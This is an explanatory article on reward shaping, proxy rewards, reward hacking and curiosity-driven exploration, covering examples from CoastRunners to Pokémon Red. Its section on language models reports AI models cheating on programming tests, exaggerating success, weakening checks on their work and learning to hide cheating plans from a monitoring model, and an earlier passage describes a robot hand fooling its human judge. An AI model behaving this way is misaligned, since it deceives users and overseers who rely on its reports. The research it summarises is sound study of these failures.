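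The rewards for single steps can still look wrong. A natural potential for the bicycle is minus the distance to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bicycle 100 metres from the goal gets 1.99 for moving a metre closer, 1 for standing still and 0.01 for moving a metre away. Circling a little farther out would earn it extra reward at every step. But the discounted total of these rewards is always 100 for a bicycle that starts 100 metres away, whether it circles, stands still or rides to the goal, so they give it no reason to circle.

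Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that any continuously varying potential gives some steps a shaping reward with the wrong sign. If the potential is positive, the agent can lose reward for a small improvement. At a potential of 50 and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.5 gets a negative shaping reward. This doesn't change the best policy, but it can mislead an agent that has only just begun to learn.

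### Conditions and limits

The proof relies on $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ disappearing, but it doesn't always disappear when episodes end. Grześ gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets 900 for choosing the first and 109 for the second, so it learns to choose the first, even though the second has the higher task reward. The same happens at any discount factor above about 0.1.

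The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. This is why the step from C to the goal subtracted 10 points in the three-state example, cancelling what the agent had gained on the way. Müller and Kudenko stress that the rule also applies when a time limit ends an episode. Otherwise, an agent could learn to wait in a high-potential state until time runs out and keep the gain.

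Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only which policy is best, not how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experience, a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial value estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state $s$. The two agents also choose their next action with the same probabilities, at least under the usual selection rules, which depend only on the differences between action values in a state. Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to an initial guess of how good each state is, which the agent corrects as it learns.

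A bad guess can slow learning a lot. In a maze, a potential based on the straight-line distance to the exit will draw the agent into any dead end near the exit. The agent will eventually learn to leave, but it might have learned faster without shaping. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

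Even a perfect potential may not make learning easy. If $\Phi(s)$ is the highest return that the agent can get from each state, the best action always has a shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal, and the result depended on the agent's initial Q-values. When these were all zero, the agent learned quickly, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. At −1, almost any action the agent tries looks better than those it hasn't tried, so it tends to repeat its early mistakes. At 1, the high starting values make it try every action, often several times.

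Müller and Kudenko note that potential-based shaping is the only form of added reward that preserves the best policy whatever the environment and the task reward. Other forms can preserve it under extra assumptions, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), but such extensions are easy to get wrong. In 2015, researchers published a method for converting any shaping reward into a potential-based one, and in 2022 others showed that the conversion could change the best policy, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025).

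The usual novelty bonuses for Montezuma's Revenge are not potential-based. The agent gets a bonus for arriving somewhere new and doesn't lose it when it leaves, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent seeking novelty even when that lowers its score.

The theorem also takes the task reward as given. If that reward is a poor measure of what the designer wants, potential-based shaping preserves the mistake.

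### The boat that didn't need to finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes such a case. Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets laid out along the route, not directly by making progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a boat with a high score would also be racing well, so it included the game in an internal set of racing benchmarks.

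The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its score was still on average 20 per cent higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the boat race as a case of bad shaping. By its account, the designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets to help it finish, but this changed the best policy because the reward wasn't potential-based. OpenAI instead describes the targets as the game's own way of keeping score.

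The two accounts call for different remedies. If the agent had a reward for finishing and the targets were an extra, a designer could replace the targets with a potential based on how many checkpoints the boat had passed in the right order. A lap of the lagoon would then earn nothing. According to Klassen's slides, Ng, Harada and Russell tested something similar on a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in sequence. But if the score was the only reward, circling was a better way to get it than racing. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it doesn't change how policies rank, so the designers would have had to change the task reward. OpenAI's account is first-hand, so CoastRunners is better described as a failed proxy reward than as failed shaping.

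OpenAI suggested training the agent on human demonstrations, asking people to judge its behaviour, or having it learn the usual goal of a race from many similar games. Human judgement can fail too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded.

### What an endless loop is worth

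In CoastRunners, the loop won on points alone. Discounting can make a loop win even when finishing earns far more points. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A boat gets 1,000 points for finishing, which takes 1,000 steps, after which the episode ends. It can instead circle a lagoon and collect 3 points at the end of every 50-step lap, forever. At the start, the two options are worth

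$$\text{finishing: } 1000\,\gamma^{999}, \qquad \text{circling: } 3\gamma^{49} + 3\gamma^{99} + 3\gamma^{149} + \dots = \frac{3\,\gamma^{49}}{1-\gamma^{50}}.$$

| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 368 | 59 |
| 0.9999 | 905 | 599 |
| 0.99999 | 990 | about 6,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, circling is worth about a hundred times as much as finishing. Discounting reduces the distant prize to almost nothing, while the first three points are only 50 steps away. A time limit of 1,000 steps wouldn't change this. The boat could then collect only 60 points in the lagoon, but nearly all of the loop's discounted value comes from the first ten laps.

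Raising the discount factor makes finishing the race the better option, but only up to a point. At 0.99999, distant rewards count so much that an endless supply of small ones outweighs a single prize of this size. A time limit would help here by cutting off the distant laps that give the loop its value.

A designer could look for a discount factor in the range where finishing earns more than looping, but that range depends on the length of the course and the value of the best loop, and the designer may not know that the loop exists. It is safer to remove the reward for repeating the loop, for example by counting each target only once.

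### Hackable proxies

CoastRunners raises the question of when a designer can safely use a proxy at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict answer. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the reward that captures what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

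$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, an agent could switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, improve its proxy score and do worse at the real task. In CoastRunners, $\pi$ could be finishing the race and $\pi'$ circling the lagoon. If no such switch is possible between any two policies, the proxy and true rewards are an *unhackable* pair.

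Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms. If the proxy rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy and the owner's true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is just a list of rooms to clean. This is because the proxy never ranks one clean room above two, even though it ignores the kitchen.

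This changes if the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1, while a policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 90 per cent of the time has a proxy return of 0.9. But the owner gets one clean room from the first policy and an average of 1.9 from the second.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return.

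The reason is that expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the agent is expected to take that action there, with later visits discounted. All policies with a given proxy return therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of these discounted visit counts, as do all policies with a given true return. If the two surfaces are not parallel, some small change in behaviour will raise the proxy return and lower the true one. Random policies allow such small changes because the agent can shift its action probabilities by any amount.

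The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning all those whose proxy return is within some small distance of the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. As long as the policies on the list don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

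Potential-based shaping passes the test because the shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the original. Almost every other proxy fails, including many that work well in practice. A proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the agent is to find them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy washes dishes badly but solves climate change. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite one experimental study of hand-made proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

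The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that improving a proxy is safe. It doesn't show which proxies will cause trouble, or how far designers can optimise one before it does.

### Loops and cheating in language models

Language models can get stuck in the same kind of loop as the boat. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. In one environment, Boat Race, the agent moves around a ring-shaped track and gets a reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The real task is to complete laps, and a hidden score measures how well the agent does this.

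They first tested four existing models with no training on the task. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto an arrow tile and back off it, even though its reasoning described this back-and-forth movement. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

This comparison is weak evidence of reward hacking. The prompts didn't mention laps or rewards, and GPT-5-mini's average reward of 9 was lower than its hidden score of 13. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did better on both measures, with a reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. A related model without extended reasoning improved its hidden score from −9 to 22 when its instructions included the goal of completing laps, so its low score was at least partly due to not knowing the task.

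The training experiments are more convincing. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, earned a reward of about 22 but had a hidden score near 0, because they had learned to step back and forth on a single arrow tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the same reward for completing laps, so the two models may have learned the loop because it was easier to find, not because it earned more reward.

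Unlike the agents that get stuck in Montezuma's Revenge, the model is competent enough to find a reward almost immediately. Training then strengthens the rewarded behaviour before the model has tried a full lap. In Absent Supervisor, another of the environments, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the model from settling on an unsafe shortcut. A small entropy bonus made no difference in either environment, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

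These models are small or no longer among the best. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, collects evidence on stronger ones. Most of it comes from programming, where the proxy is usually a set of automated tests. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. The software company Cursor used another model to check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The checking model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

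These models often plan to exploit the test, whereas the bicycle agent found its circles by trial and error. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. Telling a model not to cheat may have little effect. In a METR experiment from 2025, the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original prompt, 80 per cent with a request not to cheat, and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

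The review mostly gathers cases from tests and training runs, so it can't establish how common the problem is in everyday use. It does cite a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for models that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained severe cases.

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss. Rogero reports that models have become more sophisticated at reward hacking, but that the evidence on how often they do it is mixed. In Cursor's data, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The same was true on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except that the outliers were Anthropic's Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

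Making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, but Rogero notes that developers usually can't close every loophole. They can also use a second model to check the first one's written reasoning for plans to cheat. But if they penalise the first model for plans the second one finds, it can learn to hide its plans and keep cheating.

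## Playing video games on curiosity alone, and the television that traps the agent

With a *prediction-error reward*, an agent trains a model to predict what will happen after each action, and it receives a larger intrinsic reward when the prediction is worse. As the model improves, familiar places give less reward, so the agent has to go somewhere new to get more. Researchers usually call this kind of reward curiosity. Agents with no other reward have made progress in dozens of video games, but the same reward can keep an agent in front of a randomly changing television.

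### The intrinsic curiosity module

The most direct approach would be to predict every pixel of the next screen, but Pathak and colleagues describe a problem with it. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze can keep earning reward, because its model will never predict the position of each leaf. They argue that curiosity should cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as another driver's car, but not the leaves.

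Their *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM) therefore predicts a summary of the screen. It goes through four steps after each action:

1. An encoder network turns the screens before and after the action into two lists of 288 numbers, the *features* $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. An *inverse model* looks at both lists and guesses which action the agent took.
3. A *forward model* looks at $\phi(s_t)$ and the action $a_t$, and predicts the features of the next screen, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
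4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its intrinsic reward, with $\eta$ as a scaling constant:

$$r^I_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

These networks train while the agent plays, minimising $0.8\,L_I + 0.2\,L_F$, where $L_I$ is the inverse model's error and $L_F$ is the forward model's. Without $L_I$, the encoder could output the same numbers for every screen, which would make prediction perfect and the reward zero. The inverse model cannot infer the agent's action from two identical outputs, so including $L_I$ forces the encoder to keep information that helps identify the action. The leaves don't help identify it, so training does not push the encoder to represent them.

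Pathak and colleagues tested this in the Doom maze. The actor-critic agent had always failed when it started in a room 270 steps from the vest. With ICM, it learned to find the vest every time. It still succeeded when white noise covered 40 per cent of the image, whereas a version that predicted pixels struggled. From a room 350 steps away, ICM scored perfectly in two-thirds of its runs and the pixel version never succeeded. Replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers failed completely, so a varying reward alone doesn't explain ICM's success.

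They then removed the extrinsic reward. In Doom, the curious agent learned to walk along corridors and often crossed the whole map, while randomly moving agents tended to get stuck against walls. In Super Mario Bros., it got through more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies without being rewarded for it.

The agent's progress depended on having something new within reach. After training on Level 1, it covered an average distance of 319, in the game's units, on Level 3. After further training on Level 3 with curiosity alone, it covered only 98. It couldn't get past one difficult spot and could already predict most of what came before it, so its reward fell almost to zero and its policy slowly deteriorated. On Level 2, which looks quite different from Level 1, the same amount of further training raised the distance from 32 to 466. An agent trained only on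 Level 2 for the same amount of time reached 400.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

Pathak and several of the inventors of random network distillation then ran a much larger test, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). They trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a 3D maze. The agents used PPO and never received the game score, which the researchers used only to evaluate them afterwards.

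The study also compared four kinds of features for the forward model to predict:

| Features | Where they come from | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The screen itself | Small, irrelevant details can dominate the error |
| Random features | An encoder with random weights that never change | They may leave out something important |
| Autoencoder features | An encoder that learns to compress the screen so that another network can reconstruct it | They may include noise, and they change during training |
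| Inverse-model features | The encoder from ICM | They may leave out things the agent can't influence, and they change during training |

Pixels worked badly everywhere, and autoencoder features were somewhat unstable. Curious agents scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with inverse-model features, and in 70 per cent with random features. The paper also gives slightly lower figures, 71 and 67 per cent, for most of the training period. Random play is easy to beat in many of these games, so the results show that curiosity often helps agents score, but not that it makes them good players.

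Random features did surprisingly well, given that they require no training. Inverse-model features beat them in only 55 per cent of the games, but transferred better to new Mario levels. Both kinds helped on a level that looked like the first one, but only inverse-model features helped when the colours changed from day to night. In the largest Mario run, which used 2,048 parallel copies of the game, an agent with random features discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

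Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, which was essential for interpreting these scores. The return therefore continued into the next game, as the intrinsic return does in random network distillation. If the return stopped at "game over", a curious agent could increase it just by staying alive, whether or not it found anything new, because its reward is a squared error and so is never negative. The researchers note that a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough for a high score in Breakout. With the signal removed, dying lowers the agent's return only if what follows is less surprising than what it would otherwise have seen.

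### Does novelty lie on the path to progress?

Burda and colleagues offer two reasons why curiosity raised the score so often. Game designers guide players by putting new things along the path to progress, so an agent that looks for new things also advances. And dying returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well.

Breakout fits both explanations. Each brick the agent breaks earns points and makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall.

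Two-player Pong is a better test of the second explanation because the score can't explain the agent's behaviour. Burda and colleagues used one agent to control both paddles, so a point for one side was a point against the other. The agent learned to play ever longer rallies. Missing the ball would have brought back the familiar start of a point, and with the end-of-episode signal removed, survival alone earned nothing. Eventually the games became so long that the Atari emulator began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent.

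The first explanation holds less generally. In ordinary Pong against the computer, episodes kept getting longer after the score levelled off, so the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play.

Computer-generated mazes offer another check, because no designer has arranged their contents to lead the player anywhere. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tested agents without extrinsic reward in such mazes in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment. They measured coverage by counting the map squares each agent visited. PPO with no reward at all scored 217, but PPO with the ICM curiosity reward scored only 87. The curious agent tended to stay near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view a lot.

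We would expect this if curiosity relies on designers to put novelty in useful places. The evidence is indirect, though, because the mazes differ from Atari games in many other ways. A direct test would take one game and move the new sights away from the path to progress.

### A television with a remote control

A prediction-error reward also depends on the agent eventually being able to learn to predict whatever surprises it. If an outcome is truly random, even a perfect model will keep making errors. Suppose the reward is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a television switches at each step to one of 30 equally likely channels, a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/30, so each switch earns $\log 30$, or about 3.4, no matter how long the agent watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the television is worth about 340.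 A new room may earn more per step at first, but that reward runs out as the model learns.

This is the *noisy TV problem*. It can occur even when the agent knows the probabilities. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), the agent keeps earning reward from a display whose randomness it already understands.

Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest away. It never got there without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to get there every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

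The television drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-model features, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. The study shows this loss only as learning curves, but Savinov and colleagues measured it in numbers. In their version, random images filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. The agent had two minutes to reach a goal as often as possible and scored 10 points each time:

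| Agent | No television | 30 pictures, agent switches | Constant noise | Noise, agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without curiosity | 27.0 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| PPO with ICM | 23.8 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| PPO with episodic memory | 26.2 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| PPO with a reward for each new map square | 56.7 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

With 30 pictures, the agent with ICM lost 71 per cent of its score and the agent without curiosity lost 69 per cent, so attraction to the television can't have caused most of the damage in this test. The screen also blocks part of the view and feeds noise into the policy network. Even the agent rewarded for new map squares lost about a third of its score, although its reward depended on its true position, not what it saw.

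The same mazes contained a more convincing trap that nobody had planned. DeepMind Lab gives agents a laser-like gadget that was useless for these tasks, but the agent with ICM learned to fire it until the ammunition ran out. In the no-reward mazes, this agent's coverage was 72, against 191 for PPO alone. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) explain in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that the marks the gadget leaves on a wall are predictable in theory, but only with a better grasp of physics than a standard agent has. An event can therefore trap an agent without being random, if the agent's model can't learn to predict it.

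### Why inverse-model features let the television through

ICM could ignore white noise covering 40 per cent of the image but not a television with a remote control. Its inverse model has to work out which action the agent took, and the agent's actions affect the television but not the noise.

White noise changes in the same way whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help the inverse model predict the action. But if the agent has a remote control, a new picture is the clearest sign that it pressed the button. Training therefore pushes the encoder to represent the picture well enough to detect a change. The forward model then has to predict features that depend on a random choice of channel, so its error never goes away.

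*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested this kind of noise in MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The researchers gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. They also divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins. Without the extra action, an agent with inverse-model features visited 91 per cent of the bins. With it, the agent visited 13 per cent, the largest drop among the seven methods tested.

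The filter can also remove too much. Another driver's car may matter to the agent, but its movements don't reveal which action the agent took. Pathak and colleagues wanted their features to include such things, but training with the inverse model does little to make the encoder keep them.

### Remembering instead of predicting

Savinov and colleagues avoid the problem by not making predictions at all. Their agent stores features of what it sees during an episode and earns a bonus only for views that take more than a few steps to reach from everything in its memory. A neural network estimates whether two views are close in this sense. It learns from pairs of views in past play, where the number of steps between them is known. The bonus is

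$$b = \alpha(\beta - C),$$

where $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high if the network judges the current view to be close to something in memory. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\beta$ was 0.5 in the mazes, so a clearly familiar view earned a negative bonus. The agent stores a view only if its bonus is high enough. Otherwise the previous view would always be in memory, one step away, and nothing would ever count as new. The memory starts empty in each episode.

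Changing the channel takes one step, so the new picture shouldn't count as far away. Savinov and Lillicrap add that the agent's memory eventually contains all the shows. This second argument works for a fixed set of channels but not for fresh noise, where the network must have learned that even an unfamiliar picture may be only one step away.

In the maze without extrinsic reward, the agent with episodic memory scored 475 for coverage, more than six times the score with ICM. With goals placed farther from the agent's starting point, it scored 24.7, compared with 11.2 for ICM and 8.6 for PPO alone. A version that continued to train the distance network during play scored 40.5. But the television still lowered the basic version's score by a quarter to a half, depending on the type of noise.

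### Subtracting the noise

Another option is to keep the prediction error but subtract the part that the agent should have expected. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, train a network to predict both the next screen, $\hat\mu$, and how much each pixel is likely to vary around that prediction. The reward is

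$$r^I_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat\mu_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta\,\mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma_{t+1}),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of the predicted variances and $\eta$ now sets how much of it to subtract. For a single pixel with squared error $e^2$ and predicted variance $\sigma^2$, the network minimises

$$\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2} + \lambda \log \sigma^2.$$

Predicting a high variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so it helps only where errors are large. With $\lambda = 1$, the best variance to predict is the average squared error. If $\eta$ is also 1, the two parts of the reward cancel on average in front of a television, so the agent gains nothing by staying.

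Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this with televisions that came on when the agent took an action that otherwise did nothing. In a small grid world of connected rooms, the television severely reduced exploration by an agent with an ordinary prediction-error reward but hardly affected their own agent. In Mario and Space Invaders, where the action replaced the screen with random photographs, the television also trapped agents that used inverse-model features, random network distillation or a reward for disagreement among several models. Random network distillation has a predictable target, but if there are enough different pictures, new ones keep looking new to the agent. Without a television, however, inverse-model features and random network distillation did better than their method.

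They also found a noisy TV in an ordinary Atari game. In Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes to rob banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters another maze. An agent with inverse-model features learned to drive in and out of mazes repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or the banks' new locations. With the noise subtracted, one version of the agent learned that the police wouldn't chase it if it never robbed a bank, so it could explore freely, though in one of its five runs it stopped exploring.

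The method depends on good settings. In one grid-world test with a television, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the number of new states from 92 to 5. The estimates of variance are also less reliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent needs them most. The network also needs training on a lot of noise before it can identify it. Hou and colleagues found that, in a simple image test, the method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding random changes, and until then it rewarded random and predictable changes differently. In MountainCar, their version of this agent covered 33 per cent of the bins without noise and 13 per cent with it.

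### Rewarding progress

In 1991, the year he proposed prediction-error rewards, Jürgen Schmidhuber also suggested a different remedy, rewarding the agent for improvements in its model. The agent would then get no reward from a television in the long run, because no amount of watching makes it predictable. Pathak and colleagues considered this in 2017 but knew of no practical way to measure the improvements.

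The simplest way is to compare the model's error on a transition before and after one training update. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested it in a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, the pattern was random on every visit. They let agents move around for 35,000 steps and then measured how well their models predicted the fixed patterns:

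| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Novelty of its position, by random network distillation | 2.22 |
| Error minus an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

Rewarding improvement was much better than rewarding error, but still worse than moving at random. One problem is that the reward depends on a single random pattern, so it varies a lot. Another is that noise can still earn some reward, because a training update on a random pattern usually reduces the error on that pattern, even though it won't help with the next one.

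Bhaskara and Wang's own method starts from the improvement across everything the agent has visited, not just the latest transition. Without discounting, adding up these improvements over the whole of training makes most terms cancel, as in the proof for potential-based shaping. What remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[ e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{T+1}) \right],$$

where $e_t(\theta)$ is the error on transition $t$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Each transition contributes its error when the agent visited it, minus its error at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update. If the critic always answered zero, this would be an ordinary prediction-error reward.

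The critic's estimate came within 5 per cent of the true noise level in the random half after 400 steps. It can learn this quickly because it only has to estimate how hard a cell is to predict, not what the cell will show. The agent spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the predictable half, compared with 43 per cent for random movement. So far, Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid, where random movement is a strong competitor because there are no obstacles.

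Hou and colleagues also use a second network, but to estimate the error before an update. Their reward is

$$r^I_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current model's squared error, and $g$ predicts what this was on average for the previous version of the model after the same observation and action. For pure noise the two are equal on average, so the reward is close to zero from the start. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing, and is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gained. This doesn't rule out a high reward for learning very little.

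In MountainCar, their agent covered 76.5 per cent of the bins without noise and 67 per cent with it, the smallest drop of any method. But four of the six other methods covered more when there was no noise. In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, it visited the most states both with a flickering wall (1,434) and with noise that the agent could trigger (1,340). A method based on episodic memory visited slightly more without noise. The agent also began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation needed about 50 million. Measuring progress therefore seems to protect agents well against noise, though it sometimes leads to less exploration in a predictable environment.

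### What a curious agent's model is good for

The number of places an agent has visited doesn't measure how useful its experience was. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) presents an agent that covered an entire 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region, using features based on which states occur close together in time. Another way to judge exploration is by the *world model* it produces, a network that predicts the results of actions well enough for the agent to train on those predictions.

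*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards using the same basic agent, DreamerV3. Some rewarded curiosity, others an even spread of visits across states, and others the ability to produce clearly different outcomes. The agent first explored to earn its intrinsic reward. The researchers then trained a policy inside the resulting world model and tested how well it performed tasks that the agent had not yet practised in the real environment.

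As a group, curiosity rewards performed best overall, although the best individual method varied. In simulated body-control tasks, several methods did as well as an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the best method reached only 51 per cent of such an agent's performance.

Letting the agent practise with the task's own reward helped much more in Craftax. Never Give Up, the predecessor of Agent57, gave the best result, using a reward that combines novelty within an episode with novelty over all of training. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that kept the world model from this exploration scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the exploration took 5 million steps, so pretraining saves experience only if the agent can reuse the model for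 several tasks.

More elaborate forms of curiosity didn't reliably help. Averaged over nine settings, the gain was 17.7 per cent for a plain prediction-error reward that used the world model's own features, 12.8 per cent for ICM, and 0.8 per cent for the method with temporal features. Never Give Up was an exception, with a gain of 23.8 per cent compared with 20.1 per cent for random network distillation alone.

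In Craftax, increasing practice in imagination from 50,000 to 500,000 updates no longer improved the policy's initial performance and made the agent worse at learning from real experience afterwards. Keller and colleagues suspect that the world model simulates familiar situations accurately but represents the steps needed for further progress poorly, so extra practice commits the policy to what the agent has already learned.

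## Pokémon Red: how each added reward changed what the agent explored

In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, the player walks from town to town, catching creatures called Pokémon and training them to fight. A Pokémon that wins battles rises in *level* and gets stronger. To finish the game, the player has to beat eight gym leaders and then the Champion, which takes most people about 25 hours on a first try. The game keeps no score, so an agent learns mostly from rewards a designer adds.

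### New screens and moving water

Peter Whidden, a software engineer in Seattle, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and presented it in a viral video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The agent saw the screen and pressed buttons. To make it explore, Whidden added a novelty bonus. His program stored the screens the agent had seen and gave the agent a point whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them.

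When the threshold for "enough" was low, the agent stopped in Pallet Town, where the game begins, and stood looking at the water. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* describes animated water and grass there, and people pacing back and forth. Each movement repeats, but it takes a long time to see every combination. For example, if the water had 8 animation frames and two people could each stand on 20 squares, the agent could see 3,200 different screens without taking a step.

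This resembles the noisy TV problem, except that the scenery doesn't have to be random. A prediction model could learn the water's repeating animation, but Whidden's program only checked whether it had stored a similar screen before. He raised the threshold for novelty so that small animations no longer made a screen count as new. The agent then got through Viridian Forest to Pewter City, where the first gym is.

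A higher threshold also makes it harder for the agent to earn a reward in a new place that resembles an old one. This may be partly why the agent got stuck in Mt. Moon, a cave between the first two gyms where many passages look alike. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, it got deep into the cave but never found the way out.

Whidden's second version, published under the name PWhiddy in *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, rewards new map coordinates instead of new screens. Moving water doesn't change the agent's coordinates, and two passages that look identical have different coordinates. This version gets through the cave to Cerulean City, but it includes other changes too, so the coordinate reward may not be the only reason.

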